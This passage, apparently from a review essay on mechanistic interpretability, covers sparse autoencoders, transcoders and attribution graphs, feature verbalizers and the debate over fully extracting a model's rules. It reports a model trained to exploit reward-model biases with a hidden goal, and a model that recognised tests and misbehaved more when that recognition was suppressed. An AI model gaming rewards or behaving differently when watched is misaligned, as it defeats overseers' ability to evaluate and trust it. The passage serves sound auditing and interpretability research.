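The error is expressed as a share of the error from always predicting the average activation. With 128 features active at once, the formula gives an error of 23 per cent for 16 million features, 20 per cent for a billion and 18 per cent for a trillion. The second term, which doesn't depend on the number of features, accounts for nearly all of that last figure. These figures extrapolate far beyond the dictionaries the researchers trained. The researchers suggest that the remaining error could come from noise or from structure that SAEs don't capture, which fits the later finding of Engels and colleagues that much of the error is predictable.

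Gao and colleagues also described features by explicit patterns of tokens, which are closer to rules than English labels are. The method takes a passage that activates a feature and finds the shortest ending that still activates it at half strength or more. It then tests which tokens in that ending can be replaced without turning the feature off and marks those positions as wildcards. The resulting patterns had 97 per cent precision and 56 per cent recall for one feature, but only 6 and 5 per cent for another. Most of these tests used the much smaller GPT-2, and a list of token patterns can't express an abstract concept. But anyone can check whether a pattern matches a passage, so its errors are easy to count.

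### How attribution graphs work

A dictionary lists features without showing how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs to trace these connections. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

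The method starts by replacing the model's MLP layers with a transcoder. An SAE reproduces the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder learns to produce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, using a small number of active features. In the cross-layer version that Ameisen and colleagues use, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP layer there and of every later one:

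ŷ(l) = Σ W(m→l) a(m), summed over all layers m up to l

Here a(m) lists the activations of the features that read from layer m, W(m→l) contains what they add at layer l, and ŷ(l) is the estimated output of that layer's MLP. One feature can therefore replace a chain of similar features in successive layers. For a prompt about Copenhagen, using a separate transcoder for each layer gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version needed only features in the first layer.

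The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of its MLP layers. For a small 18-layer transformer, the replacement's most probable next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. This measures fidelity in the ordinary sense, but the test was difficult because Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they report reconstruction error instead. It was 21.7 per cent with 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token. The small model's reconstruction error was 11.5 per cent, so Haiku's replacement model is probably less faithful.

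To study a single prompt, they run the original model on it, record the difference between each MLP output and its reconstruction, and add that difference back to correct the error. They also fix the attention weights and layer normalisation divisors at their values from this run. The resulting "local" replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence of understanding.

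The corrections make the interactions between features simple enough to trace. A feature's total is now a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors, taken before the threshold that determines whether the feature turns on. Each contribution is the source's activation multiplied by a fixed weight. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.24 to a "Texas" feature, it contributes 1.2, and the attribution graph draws this as an arrow with that value.

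Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. An algorithm removes the parts with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, so researchers group features with similar meanings by hand to get a diagram that fits on a page. Ameisen and colleagues didn't measure how much of the behaviour these final diagrams explain, partly because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as one that marks the prompt as a maths problem.

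### A two-step recall in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas, then recall the capital of Texas. The model might do the same, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph from Lindsey and colleagues, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas features and this group then activate features that promote "Austin". Some arrows also run directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model partly uses a shortcut that skips Texas.

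They then tested the graph on the original model, and the results matched its arrows. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the ones that promote capitals, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the state in the model's intermediate step. They ran the model on the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. Similar replacements worked for other places, although those that weren't American states sometimes needed stronger activation. If the answer had depended only on a memorised link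 between Dallas and Austin, changing the state would not have produced the new state's capital.

Yang and colleagues had earlier found only moderate evidence that language models use the result of one recalled fact to look up a second. The exchange is stronger evidence, which a collection of triples couldn't have provided, but it covers only a few prompts.

### Why a graph for one prompt is not a rule

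The Dallas graph contains features and arrows for one city and one wording. It doesn't establish the general rule answer = capital(state(x)), meaning that the model looks up the state containing x and then that state's capital. A reader who knows what states and capitals are supplies that rule. Establishing it would require testing it on hundreds of cities and many phrasings, and counting how often it predicts the model's answer, including when the model is wrong.

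The graph may also fail to apply to other prompts because its attention weights are fixed. In the example above, the Dallas feature might have its weight of 0.24 because an attention head puts 40 per cent of its attention on "Dallas" and passes on 0.6 units per unit of activation (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24). In a longer prompt, the head might put only 10 per cent of its attention on "Dallas". The contribution would then fall from 1.2 to 0.3, which might be too little to turn on the Texas feature. The graph records the effect of the attention but not what determines it, whereas the rules that Friedman and colleagues derived for GPT-2 small specify which features attract attention.

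An arrow can also misrepresent the original model. Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both the local replacement model and the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. Long chains of arrows are therefore less reliable than short ones.

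Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves, without a fixed criterion, and the prompts weren't a random sample of what people ask Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the estimate doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour can be explained. Even for the successful prompts, they say their findings cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

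One case study shows how a plausible explanation can miss most of the mechanism. It examined a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit known biases in reward models, which score answers during training. One such bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "chocolate". Features for reward-model biases promoted this answer only weakly, while features for herbs and other ingredients promoted it more strongly, apparently because training had linked chocolate directly to recipes of any kind. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so a rule that mentioned only the bias would pass this test but leave out the stronger cause.

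One can look for rules that hold across prompts by studying the transcoder's weights without reference to a particular prompt. But most pairs of features have some weight between them, even if they are never active together, so meaningful connections are hard to pick out. Ameisen and colleagues got clearer results by considering only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

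Within this set, most connections made sense. For 36 + 59, some features detect the numbers being added. Others act like entries in a table, such as one that responds when the numbers end in 6 and 9 and promotes answers that end in 5. Other features estimate the size of the answer, which combined with the final 5 gives 95. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

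These results help with the disagreement over how medium-sized models add. Like Nikankin and colleagues, Ameisen and colleagues found several heuristics working together. They also regard their features as high- and low-precision versions of the circle-based method that Kantamneni and Tegmark described. Features for numbers that start with particular digits don't fit the circle-based account, so neither earlier account is complete. The result covers a large family of prompts and comes closer to a general rule than those of the other studies, but turning it into one would still require writing out the table entries and measuring how many sums they predict.

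Some of the complexity of a feature graph comes from the dictionary used to build it. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The rule is short: start a new line if adding the next word would push the line's character count past the width. The model represents this count as a position on a curve in its activation space, and the dictionary divides the curve into many features, each covering a range of counts. A graph of those features looks complicated even though they all track a single variable, the count, which the researchers had to identify themselves.

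### Descriptions in words

Several groups now train language models to describe their internal states in ordinary language, which could avoid the slow work of reading graphs and collecting example passages. Meng and colleagues built SAEVerbalizer, which describes SAE features from their directions alone. They cite several similar projects from 2026, some of which describe the activations on a particular passage instead of isolated features.

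SAEVerbalizer can also describe features from models other than the one it was trained on. Meng and colleagues ran two models on the same text and trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. With this map, a verbalizer built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model could describe features from the 1- and 4-billion-parameter versions. Adding two feature directions at once produced a description that combined their meanings, and reversing a direction changed the description accordingly. These results suggest that the descriptions depend on the direction itself and are not just guesses at typical labels.

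The verbalizer did best on the features its dictionaries prioritise. The dictionaries used a Matryoshka design, in which the first features have to reconstruct the activations reasonably well on their own before later ones add detail. For these early features, the largest verbalizer agreed with the existing label 80.5 per cent of the time, compared with 56.1 per cent for features from the whole dictionary that met the same quality standard. The first figure comes from only 200 features.

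A natural language autoencoder tests descriptions of activations without relying on existing labels. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must carry much of the information in the activation. Researchers could therefore score descriptions by reconstruction quality, much as they score SAEs.

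A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the words in the description have their usual meaning. Suppose the first model writes "a calm sentence about travel" for every activation that precedes a question mark. If the second model learns this convention, it could reconstruct those activations well, but the description would still mislead a human reader. Training rewards any convention that helps the second model reconstruct the activation. Researchers would have to check the description's ordinary meaning separately, for example by changing the text or the activation in the way the description implies and observing the result.

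Even a true description of a feature is less precise than a rule. For example, one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is labeled "brain sciences", and two careful readers could disagree about whether it should be active on a novel about memory loss. A token pattern or an M-of-N rule gives one answer for every input, so its fidelity is well defined, but the label's fidelity depends on which person or model decides whether it applies.

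Descriptions in words also don't determine what follows from them. A program can derive "Austin" from the triples "Dallas, located in, Texas" and "Texas, capital, Austin" by applying a fixed rule. A reader who sees the descriptions "thinking about Texas" and "about to name a capital" also expects "Austin", but only because the reader knows geography. If the model had learned the wrong capital, the reader would mispredict its answer from the same two descriptions.

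### Open dictionaries and automated investigators

Outside researchers can't repeat the work on Claude or GPT-4, but they can use dictionaries for open models. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, provides SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 family. Meng and colleagues used Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries with about 262,000 features. Qwen-Scope is a similar collection for Alibaba's Qwen models. In 2025 the company Goodfire published SAEs for DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't prevent outsiders from training a dictionary.

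Researchers also use language models as agents to do some of the investigating. Meng and colleagues describe a system from 2026 that proposes an explanation for a feature, tests it on new passages and revises it. Other agents look for problems in a whole model. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked an agent to find the hidden goal of a model trained to exploit reward-model biases. A single agent succeeded 13 per cent of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. These agents can reduce the work of investigation, but they report in prose, so someone still has to turn their findings into rules and measure the rules' fidelity.

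The forms of description with the most precise meaning have so far come from the smallest networks:

| Method | What it produces | Largest model | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decompiling to RASP | A program | About 3 million parameters | Share of inputs with matching predictions |
| Rules for attention heads | Conditions on SAE features | GPT-2 small, 124 million | Precision and recall on selected passages |
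| Verbalising features | English phrases | Gemma 3, 27 billion | Agreement with existing labels |
| Tracing a circuit by hand | Roles of attention heads | Chinchilla, 70 billion | Changes to activations |
| Attribution graphs | Labelled features and weighted arrows | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size unpublished | Changes to features |
| Feature dictionary | Directions with labels | GPT-4, size unpublished | Reconstruction and prediction error |
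| Recursive questioning | Triples | GPT-4.1, size unpublished | Web searches and repeated runs |

Triples are the exception because they are symbolic and come from a large commercial model, but the web searches measure only their accuracy, not their fidelity to the model.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows why tracing circuits by hand doesn't scale easily. It identifies attention heads in DeepMind's Chinchilla model that pick out the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Its description of how these heads work explained their behaviour when the options were labelled A to D, but only partly when the labels were random letters.

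### The dispute over whether to attempt full extraction

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the boldest proposal for extracting knowledge from large networks. A neural network would learn a skill, and AI systems would then extract what it learned as ordinary program code. Other AI systems would search for a mathematical proof that the code meets a safety specification. People would then run the code and discard the network.

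The proposal relies on the fact that a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. A short, trustworthy program can verify each step, so nobody would have to trust or understand the system that found the proof, or read the extracted code. This answers the objection that a complete description of a frontier model would be too long to read, since a proof checker can work through millions of pages.

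Nobody has extracted a program for the general abilities of a language model, and much of what such a model knows may consist of facts and loose associations. Even on simple tasks, MIPS, a method Tegmark worked on for extracting programs from neural networks, failed almost half the time. Proving how a model behaves may also be difficult, since noise in the weights weakened the guarantees from short proofs even for one-layer transformers. Replacing the network with clean code would remove this noise, along with any useful behaviour that depended on it.

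Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof applies to a formal model of the world, not to the world itself. It is possible to prove that a program never outputs a certain sequence of symbols, but proving that its outputs never harm anyone would require a formal definition of harm and a reliable model of how people and physical systems respond. Extracting perfect code from the network would not provide that definition or that model.

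Tegmark and Omohundro later joined Dalrymple, Skalse and others in writing *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which sets out a broader programme. It requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that provides a guarantee, such as a bound on the probability of harm. The paper identifies these missing components and allows several ways to obtain them, so the programme no longer depends on extracting code from an existing network. Dickson's objection still applies to the world model, which must be accurate enough for the guarantee to be meaningful.

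In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a less complete form of understanding, something like a medical scan that would detect most serious problems in a model, such as a tendency to deceive. He reasoned that training can produce such tendencies without anyone intending them, and that a model's outputs alone can't rule them out. He thought a reliable scan might be five to ten years away, while extremely capable AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He therefore called for more investment and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

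Amodei acknowledged that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts and that researchers had found only a small fraction of them. A scan can find a problem in a model without identifying every concept, but a scan that misses most of them can't show that the model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that if their present methods found no problem in a model, this would be only modest evidence that the model wasn't dangerous, since the methods could easily have missed one.

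Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think that finding complete mechanisms is the wrong goal. They point to more than a decade of work with few practical results, including the circuits in Chinchilla that explained less once the labels changed. They also argue that a terabyte-sized model can't be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Meteorologists explain storms without following every molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott want AI researchers to work from the top down in the same way, by studying patterns across many units that correspond to properties such as honesty.

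The argument from compression counts mainly against a complete, human-readable description. The two approaches also overlap in practice, since SAE features are patterns across many units too, and researchers use them to monitor and change properties such as honesty. They differ mainly in how researchers find the patterns. A top-down method starts from a chosen property, while a dictionary can reveal one that nobody thought to look for. When Templeton and colleagues studied a prompt on which Claude 3 Sonnet falsely answered that it had forgotten a word, they came across an active feature for internal conflict. Strengthening it made the model answer that it still knew the word.

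In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) on Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Simple classifiers trained on the model's raw activations worked almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of request, while classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did worse. After this disappointing test, the team lowered the priority of SAE research and moved away from complete explanations. Kantamneni and colleagues had reached a similar result.

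In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reply that these tests compare methods on a task for which SAEs offer little advantage. Researchers who already have labelled examples of harmful intent can train a classifier directly. An SAE's dictionary is more useful when researchers don't know which concepts matter. This is a reasonable defence of SAEs for exploration, but a symbolic description also needs features that reliably identify known concepts.

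In December 2025 the team set out its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, whose lead author is Neel Nanda. The essay calls progress towards complete reverse engineering disappointing and recommends starting with a concrete safety problem, choosing a task where success can be measured, and trying the simplest method first. Nanda had argued in May 2025 that interpretability would not reliably detect deceptive AI, but that no other known method would either, so it was worth having as one of several safeguards.

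When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025, the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Researchers suppressed internal representations associated with this recognition, and the model then misbehaved more often in some tests, an important finding they made without extracting any rules from the model.

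Leo Gao, who led the work on the GPT-4 dictionary, defended the original goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that understanding a mechanism helps people predict failures that tests have not yet revealed, and that researchers can measure progress by the size of the circuits they need to explain a behaviour. His recent work changes how the network learns, as Transformer Programs do. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models in which almost all weights are zero. For simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that performed equally well.

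One of these circuits closes a Python string with the correct quotation mark. One unit detects that a quotation mark is present, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. This is nearly a program, and researchers could check each step by removing the rest of the network. But the models are tiny, and Gao and colleagues estimate that training and running a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability. They are therefore also trying to link sparse models to existing ones, so that a readable circuit in the small model could help explain a behaviour of the large one.
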